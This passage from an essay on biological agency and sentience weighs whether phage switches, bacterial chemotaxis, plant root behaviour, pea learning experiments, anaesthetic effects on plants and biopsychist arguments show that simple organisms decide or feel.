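Shivam, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Timescales modulate optimal lysis–lysogeny decision switches and near-term phage reproduction*, model the decision as a probability. If *A* is the concentration of the peptide, the chance that an infection leads to dormancy is

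P(*A*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*A*/*A*₀ − 1)))

Here *A*₀ is the concentration at which dormancy and bursting are equally likely, and *k* sets how sharply the odds change around that point. If *k* is 5, for example, the chance of dormancy is under 1 per cent with no peptide and over 99 per cent at twice *A*₀. The team calculated which values would produce the most infected cells by a given time. Switching rapidly from bursting to dormancy as peptide accumulated did better than a fixed response, in a model that includes nothing to represent what the virus knows or prefers.

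A "decision" here needs only two possible outcomes and something in the surroundings that changes how likely each one is. Shivam and colleagues cite measurements showing that phage lambda goes dormant about 20 per cent of the time when one virus infects a cell and about 80 per cent when five do. Other phages have switches that work differently.

Biologists vary in how literally they take the word "decide". Erez and colleagues write without quotation marks that phages decide and that they "measure" the peptide. Brady, Quiles-Puchalt and colleagues (2021), in *The arbitrium system controls prophage induction*, put "decide" in quotation marks but also describe viruses as "sophisticated social agents". This is harmless as shorthand. A coin-sorting machine also measures each coin and sends it down one chute or another, and we don't suppose it has considered the alternatives. The phage's switch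 evolved by natural selection, whereas an engineer designed the machine's, but this difference doesn't make the phage any more able to consider alternatives.

### How a bacterium swims towards food

Many bacteria do something that looks more like pursuing a goal. *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium, swims by rotating long filaments called flagella. When they all turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell roughly straight ahead for about a second, a movement called a run. When some turn clockwise, the bundle separates and the cell tumbles briefly, which leaves it pointing in a roughly random direction.

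The bacterium can't steer towards food, but it tumbles less often when the concentration of a nutrient is rising. Its runs towards the food therefore last longer than its runs away, and over many runs it drifts towards the food. Biologists call this chemotaxis.

To do this, the bacterium has to compare the concentration now with the concentration a few seconds ago. Nutrient molecules bind to receptors on its surface, which quickly makes tumbling less likely. More slowly, enzymes attach small chemical tags to the receptors, which bring tumbling back to its usual rate. Binding reflects the present concentration, and the tags reflect the recent past. The tags lag behind while the concentration is rising, so the run continues, but they catch up once it stays the same, however high it is. Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland demonstrated this comparison over time in 1972 by suddenly mixing bacteria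 into a uniform solution containing more of an attractive chemical. There was no gradient to follow, yet the bacteria swam smoothly for a while, as they would if swimming up one.

So the bacterium has a memory, but it lasts only a few seconds and holds very little. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde point out in *Defining Agency* (2009) that *E. coli* has no access to its own movement through space. It receives only a series of changes in concentration. An observer sees a cell heading for the sugar, but nothing in the cell represents the sugar as having a location.

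### Which of them is an agent?

Barandiaran and colleagues propose that even the simplest agent must meet three conditions. One is individuality, meaning that the system's own activity, rather than an observer, sets the boundary between it and its surroundings. They describe such a system as a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down if isolated from the rest.

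An agent must also be a source of its own activity, meaning that it sometimes changes how it interacts with its surroundings. The wind carries a gliding bird, but the bird can still do this with small wing movements. When a mother cat warms her kitten, the kitten benefits but isn't the agent of the warming.

The remaining condition is that the activity can succeed or fail by the system's own norms. For a cell, the basic norm is to keep its network of processes going. Parkinson's tremors come from the person's own body, but they don't succeed or fail by any such norm, so they aren't actions.

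A bacterium swimming up a nutrient gradient meets Barandiaran and colleagues' criteria for agency. It builds and repairs itself, including its membrane, it changes the rotation of its own flagella, and it needs the nutrients it reaches to keep going. They limit their example to chemotaxis that depends on the cell's metabolism. This limit matters because *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals that it can't use as food, as Julius Adler showed in 1969. Swimming towards those chemicals does nothing for the cell, which does it because similar chemicals fed its ancestors.

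A virus particle outside a cell clearly doesn't decide or want anything. It is a piece of DNA or RNA in a protein coat, sometimes with a membrane, and it does nothing to maintain itself. *Organisms as Agents of Evolution* (Ball, 2023), a survey of work on biological agency, names the philosopher Alvaro Moreno among those who doubt that agency extends to viruses, which it describes as lacking the autonomy of true agents.

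Some biologists reply that we should look at the infected cell, or "virocell", rather than the particle. On one view, described in *Cellular and Natural Viral Engineering in Cognition-Based Evolution* (Miller, Reber and colleagues, 2023), the virocell is the virus proper and the particles are more like spores or seeds. Similarly, *Communication between Viruses Guides Lysis–Lysogeny Decisions* (Abedon, 2017), a commentary on the discovery of the arbitrium system, classes the system as communication between infected bacteria.

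An infected cell has a boundary and a working metabolism, but it had both before the virus arrived. Bursting destroys them, so it can't be an exercise of the cell's minimal agency. Dormancy is a better candidate because the cell survives, though it would also have survived if the virus had never infected it.

In *Viruses as Living Processes*, Dupré and Guttinger identify the virus with the whole repeating cycle of infection, copying and release. The virus particle is then one temporarily stable stage of this cycle, as a chrysalis is one stage of a butterfly's life. They think there are good reasons to call viruses alive. On their view, bursting a cell helps the virus persist because it releases particles for the next round, and each stage of the cycle depends on the others.

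This is the best case for counting viruses as agents, but it stretches the idea of an individual a long way. The cycle is spread across huge numbers of particles and cells, maintains no boundary around itself, and relies on its hosts' metabolism. If persisting through copies were enough to make something an agent, any lineage would seem to be an agent in addition to the organisms in it. Whether we call viruses alive makes little difference to whether they are agents. It matters more to biopsychists, who hold that every living thing feels and so need to know which things are alive.

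### Does a virus want to survive?

In bacteria, the two sources of biological goals, natural selection and self-maintenance, mostly coincide, because bacteria that kept themselves going left more descendants. In viruses they do not, which makes it easier to distinguish an as-if goal from a thing's own goal. A thing has an as-if goal when selection has shaped it so that it looks as if it is pursuing something. It has its own goal when it regulates what it does in ways that keep it closer to that end.

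Biologists often use the language of goals without meaning it literally. Ball writes that Colin Pittendrigh introduced the word "teleonomy" in 1958 so that biologists could discuss apparently purposeful behaviour without implying that the purposes were real. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes between biologists treating an organism as an agent, whose traits are means to survival or reproduction, and treating natural selection as the agent, as when they write that Mother Nature chose a design. He thinks the first approach makes most sense when an organism's traits work together towards one overall goal. A bacterium with an active virus in it doesn't meet that standard, because the viral genes promote bursting the cell and the bacterium's own genes do not.

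If we say "the virus wants to survive", it is hard to identify what survives. Many phages leave their coat outside when they infect a cell, so the original particle does not survive a successful infection. If the cell bursts, it releases many new particles. What persists is a sequence of genes, in copies, and we can explain this without mentioning wants. Phages whose genes led to dormancy when hosts were scarce left more copies than phages whose genes didn't.

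Brady and colleagues deleted *aimR* from SPβ, a relative of phi3T, and found that dormant viruses without it produced far fewer particles when reactivated. They then let the damaged phages evolve until they killed bacteria in the normal pattern again. Several had acquired mutations in another gene and behaved almost exactly like the original virus, even though they still lacked *aimR*. The population recovered because phages that happened to carry useful mutations spread, without any individual virus correcting its own fault. By contrast, a bacterium that sets off in the wrong direction tumbles sooner and may be swimming the right way within seconds.

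The virus therefore only appears to have a goal, and that apparent goal is to make more copies of itself, which isn't quite the same as survival. The bacterium has a goal of its own in the modest sense that it regulates its behaviour in a way that keeps it alive. Having a goal in this sense doesn't require deliberation. Aristotle, whom Ball quotes, thought it absurd to deny purpose merely because we don't see an agent deliberating.

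That still doesn't show that the bacterium wants anything in the everyday sense, which would involve being pleased to get it and frustrated to miss it. Chemotaxis also doesn't meet the standard for goal-directed action, because the bacterium hasn't learned what its swimming leads to. We can't tell from how the flagella work whether self-maintenance could itself involve feeling.

### Why switching is weak evidence of sentience

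Switching between alternatives in response to information is a poor marker of sentience because so many things do it. The Weizmann Institute's *Small-molecule communication between viruses*, a page by the discoverers of the arbitrium system, reports that such communication guides dormancy in more than 1,000 phages. *Decoding phage communication* (Abed, Sholeh and colleagues, 2026) describes other phages that respond to signals their hosts produce, and some that respond to general conditions such as a stressed host. For example, one phage of the cholera bacterium switches to bursting cells when it detects a molecule that the bacteria use to signal their own numbers.

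We can explain this kind of switching equally well with or without feeling, so it is a poor marker of sentience. If almost everything alive switches in this way, and coin sorters do too, then P(marker given not sentient) in Bayes' rule is close to 1, and seeing the marker barely changes the odds. This assumes that phages don't feel, but the coin sorter example supports the same conclusion and assumes only that coin sorters don't feel, which hardly anyone disputes. Tracing the phage's switch down to its molecules wouldn't prove that the phage doesn't feel, because brains also consist of molecules.

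Miller and colleagues disagree with much of this picture. They hold that all living cells are cognitive, measure information and use it to solve problems, and have a sense of self that they act to protect. They don't explicitly attribute all of this to viruses, but they describe viruses as "active biological players" that engineer living things together with cells. As evidence, they cite ocean bacteria and their phages, which have repeatedly exchanged genes for photosynthesis, which helped the bacteria spread into waters with different amounts of light.

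Their claim about cells is true if basic cognition is, as they define it, the capacity to "sense the environment and discriminatingly respond to it". *E. coli* does that, and an infected cell with the arbitrium system arguably does too. But knowing something ordinarily takes more than responding to it. A mercury thermometer responds to temperature without knowing that the room is cold. Swapping photosynthesis genes doesn't require knowledge either, because selection would preserve useful exchanges even if they all began by accident.

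Miller and colleagues make a similar jump about virus-like particles, empty shells that viral proteins can form without any viral genes inside. They admit that nobody knows how these shells benefit viruses, but argue that they must have some role because so many viruses have produced them for so long. The shells needn't have a role, because proteins that assemble easily around viral DNA may also assemble when there is none, and natural selection won't eliminate this waste if it barely affects the virus's reproduction.

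## Do plants meet the criteria?

Aristotle thought that plants could feed themselves and reproduce but had no sensation. Biologists now know that plants detect light, gravity, touch, chemicals and damage, and that signals pass between their roots, stems and leaves. A plant must coordinate far more than a bacterium does, because its many cells have to grow in ways that fit together, and it does so without neurons.

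Segundo-Ortin and Calvo (2023), in *Plant sentience?*, argue that researchers should investigate feeling in plants as rigorously as in animals. They think plants get left out because people wrongly believe that plant behaviour is inflexible and underestimate what plants' electrical signals do. They use "sentience" broadly, to mean felt experience of any kind. The article drew thirty commentaries, many of them critical. In their reply, Calvo and Segundo-Ortin warn against a double standard, suggesting that if flexible behaviour counts as evidence of feeling in an octopus, perhaps it should also count in a pea.

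### Sweeter nectar and risky roots

Some plant behaviour is quick. Veits and colleagues (2019) played recordings of flying bees and moths to a species of evening primrose, *Oenothera drummondii*. According to *Is There a Role for Sound in Plants?*, a 2022 review, the flowers vibrated and their nectar became sweeter within three minutes. A live bee had the same effect. The volume of nectar stayed the same, so the flowers hadn't simply lost water. Flowers without petals didn't respond, and neither did flowers under glass, which suggests that the petals pick up the sound.

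Sweeter nectar probably attracts pollinators, but a useful response can still be a reflex. A flower needn't weigh options to sweeten its nectar whenever it vibrates in a certain way.

In another experiment, the plants' behaviour looks more like choice. Dener and colleagues (2016) grew pea plants with two roots, each in its own pot. Both pots received the same average amount of nutrients, but the supply was steady in one and fluctuated in the other. Lee, Segundo-Ortin and Calvo (2023), in *Decision Making in Plants*, report that the plants favoured the fluctuating pot when the average was very low, and the steady pot when the average was enough to meet their needs. Risk sensitivity theory predicts this pattern. An animal does better to gamble on a larger meal if it would starve on the small, reliable one, but has little to gain from gambling if it already gets enough.

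Peas could produce the same pattern without comparing the pots. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a root grows by 0, 1, 4, 7 and 8 units at nutrient levels of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. In poor soil with an average level of 1, a steady supply produces 1 unit of growth, while a supply that alternates between 0 and 2 produces an average of 2. In richer soil with an average level of 3, a steady supply produces 7 units, while one that alternates between 2 and 4 produces an average of 6. Each root follows the same fixed rule and has no information about the other pot, yet the plant grows more roots in the variable pot when the soil is poor and in the steady pot when it is rich, as if it were choosing how much risk to take.

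This explanation may be wrong. Lee and colleagues point out that when one part of a root system grows more, another part often grows less, so plants coordinate growth across the whole organism. To find out whether roots respond to each other, an experiment has to vary what each one receives. *The Effects of Nutrient Dynamics on Root Patch Choice* (2010) did this with 360 split-root peas, covering every pairing of five nutrient regimes: steadily low, average or high, rising, and falling. Lee and colleagues report that some plants invest more in roots where nutrients are rising than in roots where they are higher but not rising. To do this, a plant must compare present conditions with past ones, which swimming bacteria also do.

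### Do plants decide?

Lee and colleagues say that an organism decides when it chooses between courses of action by evaluating them using information it has collected. They think bacteria and plants both meet this definition. For example, dodder, a parasitic plant, grows towards a tomato plant in preference to wheat. If only wheat is nearby, it grows towards the wheat, though more slowly.

Whether plants decide in this sense depends on what "evaluating" means. If it means that information about the surroundings changes growth in ways that tend to help the plant, then plants decide. But if it requires representing two options and comparing them, the experiments on roots don't show that plants do this. Plants do have minimal agency, since they regulate their exchanges of water, light and nutrients in ways that keep them alive.

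Even getting through a maze needn't involve planning ahead. Maize roots in a Y-shaped maze grow towards some airborne chemicals and away from others. In *Debunking a myth*, Mallatt, Blatt and colleagues (2020) describe an experiment in which amoebas and human cancer cells found their way through mazes by breaking down the attractive chemical around them. This left less of the chemical nearby than further ahead, and the cells moved towards the higher concentration, round corners, to the source.

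A common objection is that growth isn't behaviour. Lee and colleagues reply that plants do move, mainly by growing, and that behaviour doesn't require movement. The definition they rely on counts the internally coordinated responses of whole organisms as behaviour, but it excludes responses "more easily understood as developmental changes", and root growth seems to be one of these. Growth in response to conditions need not involve a choice. For example, the bones in a tennis player's racket arm thicken with use.

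Lee and colleagues are right that slowness is a poor reason to deny that plants choose. Speed is also a poor reason to think that they do. A Venus flytrap closes quickly, but we have no more reason to think it deliberates than to think a root does. Speed and movement matter less than whether the plant has learned what its response leads to. Goal-directed action depends on an outcome's current value. To test for it, researchers could train a plant to grow towards a cue for a nutrient, give it plenty of that nutrient, and see whether it still followed the cue. They would first need to show that plants can learn what a cue predicts.

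### Can a pea learn?

Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Learning by Association in Plants*, reported that peas can learn by association. Their experiment followed Pavlov's method, in which a dog learns that a sound predicts food. They grew 45 pea seedlings in Y-shaped mazes, with blue light in place of food and the breeze from a small fan in place of the sound. For three days, the seedlings had three one-hour sessions of light a day and were otherwise kept in darkness. The fan came on before the light, blowing from the same arm as the light for some seedlings and from the opposite arm for others. The light changed sides between sessions so that the seedlings couldn't learn to favour one side.

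On the fourth day, 26 seedlings received only the fan, placed so that it predicted light in the arm opposite the one last lit. The other 19 received neither fan nor light, and all of them grew towards the arm last lit. Among the seedlings tested with the fan, 62 per cent of those trained with fan and light in the same arm grew towards the fan, and 69 per cent of those trained with them in opposite arms grew away from it. Gagliano and colleagues concluded that the seedlings had learned what the fan predicted.

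These percentages correspond to 17 of the 26 seedlings. The difference from the undisturbed seedlings is large, but the fan might have caused it by disrupting growth towards the last light, without any learning. If the disrupted seedlings had grown left or right at random, at least 17 of 26 would have grown in the predicted direction about one time in twelve. A second experiment adds some support for learning, since most seedlings trained and tested during their daytime again grew in the predicted direction, while those trained at other times in their daily cycle did not.

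*Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants* (Markel, 2020) repeated the experiment with more plants. An observer who didn't know how each plant had been trained recorded which way it had grown. Markel excluded about 40 per cent of the plants because they had grown too fast or too slowly, which left 203 in the four main groups. The direction of growth did not differ significantly between trained plants tested with the fan and those tested without it, whether the fan and light had been together during training (P = 0.34) or apart (P = 0.39).

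Markel's undisturbed plants showed only a slight tendency to grow towards the last light. In *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* (2020), Gagliano and colleagues object that this made the test unsuitable. Pavlov couldn't have trained a dog that was indifferent to food. They suspect that light leaked between Markel's mazes, which stood closer together than theirs.

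Markel (2020), in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'*, admits that the closer spacing raised the background light, but doubts that this explains the difference, because most of the light reaching each seedling came from inside its own maze. Markel finds the original result more surprising, because every undisturbed seedling followed a single hour of light even though the light in earlier sessions had come from the other side. Experiments on growth towards light usually last at least three hours, and seedlings of thale cress, a small plant common in laboratories, have barely begun to bend after one.

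Markel's experiment is therefore only weak evidence that peas can't learn, but the evidence that they can is also weak. When Markel wrote, nobody had published a successful replication of Gagliano and colleagues' finding. *Debunking a myth* cites Adelman's review of earlier studies of plant learning, which found mixed results and no replicated positive results. *Vegetal memory through the lens of transcriptomic changes*, a 2024 review, nevertheless treats Gagliano and colleagues' finding as demonstrated.

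Even a successful replication would show only one simple association, of a kind that people can apparently learn without awareness. This falls far short of unlimited associative learning, which is Ginsburg and Jablonka's marker of sentience. In a 2021 paper on plant sentience, they worry that calling plants sentient could set back the protection of animals. That is a reason to choose words carefully, but it isn't evidence about whether plants feel.

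### Signals without neurons

Segundo-Ortin and Calvo also point to the electrical impulses that plants produce, some of which travel long distances through the phloem, the tissue that carries sugars. Mallatt and colleagues report that these impulses travel at 0.04 to 0.6 metres per second, compared with 0.5 to 100 in animals. Cuts and burns trigger a different signal, the variation potential, which is the nearest thing in plants to the nerve signals that lead to pain. It travels at about a millimetre per second, or a metre in about a quarter of an hour. A plant can produce a new one only every ten minutes to several hours.

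A slow creature might have slow feelings, so what a plant's signals do matters more than how fast they travel. Mallatt and colleagues argue that plant impulses mainly regulate water and salts. The impulses cause cells to lose potassium and chloride, which changes how much water the cells hold and helps open and close the pores in leaves. Animal nerve impulses have no such effect on a cell's water balance. Robinson, Blatt and colleagues, in their commentary on Segundo-Ortin and Calvo, compare the plant's vascular system to blood vessels rather than nerves. Williams, in *Plants have neither synapses nor a nervous system*, summarises an argument by Robinson and Draguhn that none of the contacts between plant cells could support transmission like that between neurons.

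*Plants Neither Possess nor Require Consciousness* (Taiz, Alkon and colleagues, 2019) argues against plant consciousness using Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt's hypothesis that consciousness requires a brain of a certain complexity, which only vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods have. Taiz also told UC Santa Cruz (2019) that a brain uses a lot of energy and would give a plant no advantage. Solé thinks that rooted organisms that adapt by changing their form are unlikely to have the cognitive complexity that sentience requires.

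These arguments show that plants have no brains and probably don't need them. To conclude that plants feel nothing, we also have to assume that only brains produce feeling. Feinberg and Mallatt's survey can't establish this because it covers only animals. Critics who say that fish can't feel because they have no neocortex make a similar assumption.

The lack of integration is a more serious problem for plant sentience. Dołȩga, Siekierski and Cleeremans (2023) see no clear evidence that plants combine information about their own states, their own movements and their surroundings. Bennett (2023), in *Cognition is not evidence of sentience*, compares the plant body to a colony in which each organ processes information locally. He thinks something like cognition could still arise from the whole system. But if there is feeling in an oak, it isn't clear whether the whole tree feels or each branch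 or root tip does. By contrast, an octopus has many neurons in its arms, but signals from a wound still reach its central brain.

### The argument from anaesthetics

Charles Darwin found that ether and chloroform stopped a sundew's tentacles from bending and a Venus flytrap from closing. Claude Bernard used ether to immobilise the leaves of *Mimosa pudica*, which normally fold when touched. According to *Touch, light, wounding*, a 2024 review, the plants can move again within minutes of the anaesthetic being removed. Ether makes people unconscious, and *Anaesthetics and plants* (2021) proposes the hypothesis that plants may also have some awareness that it removes.

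In people, however, anaesthesia removes awareness as well as preventing movement, whereas the experiments on plants show only the loss of movement. Scherzer, Huang and colleagues (2022) found that ether stops touch from setting off the signals that excite the trap (*Ether anesthetics prevents touch-induced trigger hair calcium-electrical signals excite the Venus flytrap*). This is enough to explain why the trap stays open. A muscle relaxant can likewise paralyse a surgical patient without removing awareness.

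Ether also affects much more than movement. *Diethyl ether anesthesia inhibits phototropic response in Arabidopsis thaliana* (2026) explains that ether dissolves in the fatty membranes around cells and binds to many different proteins. In that experiment, ether stopped thale cress from bending towards light by disrupting the movement of auxin, a growth hormone. Auxin normally builds up on the shaded side of a stem, which then grows faster and tips the plant towards the light. Anaesthetics also disrupt germination and responses to wounding. We can explain why ether interferes with germination without assuming that seeds are conscious.

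The local anaesthetic lidocaine makes the inference look even weaker. In people, it works by blocking a type of sodium channel that plants don't have. Yet *Mimosa* leaves stop folding when the roots take up lidocaine, while Venus flytraps are unaffected. *Effect of the General Anaesthetic Ketamine on Electrical and Ca2+ Signal Propagation* (2024) suggests that lidocaine has other targets in plants. So a drug can have similar visible effects on a plant and a person for different reasons.

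*Anaesthetics and plants* accepts that anaesthetics act on many proteins, but says this is no reason to exclude plants from research on how anaesthesia works. That seems fair, since plants may well help explain how these drugs block electrical signals. But that wouldn't show that plants have any awareness to lose.

### The eight criteria applied

The eight criteria that Birch and colleagues applied to octopuses and crabs give a clearer picture of where plants fall short.

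| Criterion | Do plants meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nociceptors | Only on a loose reading | They detect cuts and burns, but have no nerve endings |
| 2. Integrative brain regions | No | They have no brain |
| 3. Connections | No | There are no brain regions for damage signals to reach |
| 4. Effects of painkillers | No | Anaesthetics suppress wound responses, but also germination and growth towards light |
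| 5. Motivational trade-offs | Untested in the required form | Roots respond to combinations of conditions, but this may not involve weighing harm against reward |
| 6. Flexible self-protection | Not shown | Wounds trigger chemical defences, which is different from tending a particular wound flexibly |
| 7. Associative learning | Not shown | The result with peas lacks replication, and the fan predicted light rather than harm |
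| 8. Valuing painkillers | Untested | The anaesthetic studies didn't let injured plants choose a painkiller |

Plants therefore meet at most one criterion. On Crump and colleagues' scale, this makes their sentience "unknown or unlikely". "Unknown" is arguably the better word, because researchers have barely tested criteria 5 and 8 in plants.

Plants are further from meeting criterion 4 than they may seem. The effect of a drug that shuts down most of what a plant does is much weaker evidence than the effect of the anaesthetic in Crook's octopus experiment, because we would expect the same result whether or not the plant was in pain.

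Criterion 5 is most worth testing. Researchers could give a root two patches of soil, one with both salt and nutrients and the other with nutrients only, and vary the amounts. If the root weighed salt against nutrients flexibly, the effect of the salt would depend on how good the alternative patch was, as in the dispute over bees. A positive result would not show whether the weighing happened across the whole plant or only in the root tip.

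If we drop criteria 2 and 3 to allow for the list's bias towards brains, octopuses meet five of the remaining six, true crabs meet four, and plants still meet one at most. So the bias doesn't explain the gap, although some of the gap may be due to how little anyone has tested plants.

### Is cognition evidence of feeling?

Bennett accepts that plants can respond to a problem in advance, for example by monitoring their surroundings and changing how they grow before they run short of nutrients. He adds that these may still be hard-wired responses to cues that predict trouble. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo conclude from such abilities in plants that "there is no reason to assume that they are incapable of sentience too". Bennett replies that this shows only that we can't rule sentience out, and that no amount of evidence for plant cognition would be evidence for plant sentience.

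He is right about the inference, but his general claim is too strong. People seem to need awareness for reversal learning, so finding it in an octopus makes it more likely that the octopus feels. Finding it in a pea should raise our estimate for peas too, though from a much lower starting point. But the abilities that plants have actually shown are similar to ones that people and machines can exercise without awareness. Ten Cate also complains that Segundo-Ortin and Calvo call plant behaviour "cognitive" on looser grounds than researchers usually require for animals, which would be a double standard in favour of plants.

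In their reply, Calvo and Segundo-Ortin grant that cognition doesn't by itself imply sentience, so a plant could have cognition and feel nothing. This makes their position more reasonable, but it means the case for plant sentience needs a different kind of evidence.

Ivanchei, Coucke and Cleeremans (2023), in *Dissociation between conscious and unconscious processes as a criterion for sentience*, propose looking for that evidence in a contrast between conscious and unconscious processing within the same organism. In an experiment they cite, rhesus monkeys had to find a target on a screen after a cue to its location. Cues shown for long enough to see helped them find it faster, while cues too brief to see slowed them down. These opposite effects suggest that the monkeys were aware of the longer cues and that this awareness affected their performance.

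Ivanchei and colleagues suggest comparing stimuli that have only local effects on a plant with stimuli that lead to a larger, coordinated movement. It is hard to see how this would reveal feeling. A scratch reddens a small patch of a person's skin, while an infection raises the temperature of their whole body, but that doesn't mean the person consciously controls the fever. In monkey studies, researchers can choose cues based on which ones people report seeing, but they have no comparable way to predict which of a plant's responses would be conscious.

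The test could also miss feeling where it exists. Ivanchei and colleagues argue that the leading theories of consciousness all describe unconscious processes as well as conscious ones, but those theories are mostly about human brains. A very simple creature might feel something without having two separate ways of handling the same stimulus.

In *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, Rosciglione (2026) concludes more cautiously that the research supports at most a minimal, non-conscious kind of plant cognition. She would call an organism cognitive only if it combines several signals according to context, selects flexibly among responses, uses information beyond the immediate stimulus, and adjusts as a whole. The experiments on roots fit her conclusion well, though they can't rule out that feeling accompanies this cognition.

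Some philosophers have proposed, as a compromise, that plants may be "quasi-sentient". They argue that sentience evolved gradually and comes in degrees, so plants could have feelings too faint for us to imagine and a small degree of moral standing. The term covers two different possibilities. If a plant has very faint feelings, it is sentient, and we need evidence of those feelings. If it has only some of the abilities that usually accompany feeling, such as integrating signals, it may feel nothing. Gradual evolution doesn't help us choose between these, because the abilities could have appeared long before any feeling did.

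## Does keeping itself alive show that an organism feels?

Plants and bacteria show few of the markers of sentience designed for animals with brains. Biopsychists think the search for markers rests on a wrong assumption, because they hold that an organism feels simply by being alive. If they are right, how simple an organism is and what it can learn don't affect whether it feels.

The German biologist Ernst Haeckel introduced the term "biopsychism" in 1892. According to *Could All Life Be Sentient?* (Thompson, 2022), Haeckel contrasted it with panpsychism, the view that all matter feels pleasure and pain, and with zoopsychism, which now usually means the view that animals are the only organisms that feel. Haeckel himself favoured panpsychism. Later biopsychists have mostly argued from what it takes to be alive.

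### What keeping oneself alive involves

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed in the 1970s that living things are those that continually produce themselves, a process they called autopoiesis. In a cell, chemical reactions make the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together for the reactions to continue. A bakery is not autopoietic, because it makes bread but relies on builders for its walls.

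Self-production turned out to be too weak a definition of life. A chemical bubble can have a membrane that promotes its own renewal but no metabolism inside. It produces itself, but does not respond when a change in its surroundings is about to destroy it. In 2005 Ezequiel Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity, a system's ability to detect when conditions are pushing it towards the limits of its survival and to act to stay within them. A person who starts shivering long before the cold could kill them is adaptive in this sense, and so is a bacterium that swims towards food.

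Living things are also precarious, which is the enactivists' word for having processes that run down when separated from the whole. An enzyme taken out of a cell eventually breaks down, and nothing replaces it.

Because an organism can fail to keep itself going, things can be good or bad for it. Sugar, for example, is good for a cell that would run down without it. Varela used the term "sense-making" for the way an organism, by regulating itself, gives the things around it a significance they wouldn't otherwise have. His work led to this form of enactivism, which explains life and mind with the same concepts, such as agency and value. Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of an agent belongs to this tradition, and anything that engages in sense-making has minimal agency. So if sense-making requires feeling, minimal agency does too.

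### An interest in going on

In 1966, the philosopher Hans Jonas argued from metabolism that even a single cell has a subjective point of view. Unlike a stone, which lasts by keeping the same matter, an organism has to keep replacing its matter and dies if it stops. Jonas compared it to the crest of a wave, which travels on while the water in it changes. He thought that metabolism therefore involves an "absolute interest of the organism in its own being and continuation".

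For Jonas, even a bacterium has an interest in staying alive, but this interest belongs to its whole way of existing and isn't a separate psychological state added to its chemistry. This makes his claim easier to accept but less useful to a biopsychist. A company must keep replacing its staff and stock to exist, and a new contract can be in its interest, but we don't suppose that the company itself minds going bankrupt. An organism's interest doesn't imply feeling if it is only a need to keep working, and metabolism alone doesn't show that the organism has any further interest.

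Varela moved towards Jonas's view. In a conversation with the Dalai Lama in 1987, he said that an amoeba distinguishes what it likes from what it doesn't and is sentient in that sense, but that he would not attribute consciousness of pain or pleasure to it. He and Maturana had earlier held that value exists only for someone observing the organism, but in 2002 he and Andreas Weber argued that it exists for the organism itself, and that the organism's unending need establishes "a subjective perspective" even in the simplest cases. Thompson points out that Weber and Varela never explicitly mention sentience, and that neither they nor Jonas explain why an organism that responds to what is good for it must also feel something.

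The biologist Lynn Margulis was less cautious. In *What Is Life?* (1995), she and Dorion Sagan wrote that "every autopoietic cell is conscious", and described the simplest consciousness as awareness of the outside world, which might begin just beyond a cell's membrane. If awareness means responding to chemicals, bacteria certainly have it, but we don't know whether they feel. If it means feeling, Margulis and Sagan are, as Thompson says, stating a conviction without arguing for it.

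Meincke (2023) defends a position like Jonas's and attributes choice and "taking a stand on life" to all living agents. Jablonka and Ginsburg, proponents of unlimited associative learning, object in *Living and Experiencing* that such descriptions merely restate what it is to be alive.

They suspect that biopsychists lack a word for being a subject without a mind, and use "sentience" to fill the gap. An organism can be distinct from its surroundings, act on them, and react differently to changes it caused than to other changes, all without any experience. This explanation fits *De-anthropomorphizing the mind* well. The paper attributes some sentience to all living things, but its table of abilities lists bacteria as having "no subjective experience". On the definition used here, that makes bacteria non-sentient.

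### Thompson's argument in five steps

Thompson is an enactivist who feels the pull of biopsychism, so he sets out how an enactivist could argue for it. In simpler words, the argument goes like this:

1. Any precarious, self-sustaining system that regulates itself to stay within the limits of its survival responds to events as good or bad for it.
2. A living cell is the simplest chemical system of this kind.
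3. Responding to events as good or bad involves motivation, meaning that the system feels attracted or repelled, and with it positive or negative affect.
4. So responding in this way requires motivation and affect.
5. So everything that produces and regulates itself as a cell does has motivation and affect, and is therefore sentient.

The first two steps are standard enactivist claims, and the last two follow if the third is true. The third relies on an ambiguity in words such as "attracted". A bacterium is attracted to sugar in that it tends to end up where the sugar is, whereas a hungry child is attracted to a cake in that she wants it and would enjoy it. The first two steps establish attraction only in the bacterium's sense, but the conclusion requires it in the child's.

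There are two ways to bridge this gap. One is to show that an organism couldn't conceivably respond to good and bad conditions without feeling, but it seems conceivable that it could. When a person's blood sugar rises, their pancreas releases insulin, which helps keep them alive, and they don't feel it happen. Thompson warns against arguing from cases like this to bacteria, because unconscious processes in people may depend on the conscious lives they belong to, and a bacterium is a different form of life. That is a good reason not to conclude that bacteria feel nothing. Still, the example shows that even in a being that feels, a response can help it survive without being felt, so we can't infer feeling from the response alone.

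The other way is to argue that feeling best explains what organisms do. Thompson doesn't find this convincing either, as long as we can explain the behaviour without mentioning feeling.

He also notices that the first step applies to too many things. Immune systems and insect colonies may also be precarious systems that sustain and regulate themselves, but we don't usually think of an ant colony as a single thing that suffers. If the third step were true in general, the colony itself would feel, in addition to the ants. A biopsychist who wants to avoid this conclusion has to identify something beyond self-maintenance that is special about organisms.

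Thompson takes another argument from Jonas. Jonas thought that someone who knew only physics and chemistry would see molecules moving but would never notice that some of them formed a living individual. We recognise life because we are alive ourselves, and our own experience of being alive includes feeling. Perhaps, then, we can't understand other organisms as living without attributing some feeling to them.

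But a thing needn't have whatever we need in order to recognise it. A person might understand what it means for a letter to be lost because they have been lost themselves, but the letter doesn't feel lost. Thompson accepts that this argument is about how we make sense of life and doesn't settle scientific questions such as whether a swimming bacterium senses its own movement.

### Is the case for animals only any better?

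In *Mind in Life* (2007), Thompson tentatively restricted sentience to animals with nervous systems, for reasons he no longer finds compelling. One reason was that feeling something requires being able to form intentions about it. He now thinks this confuses having a feeling with being able to recognise it as one's own.

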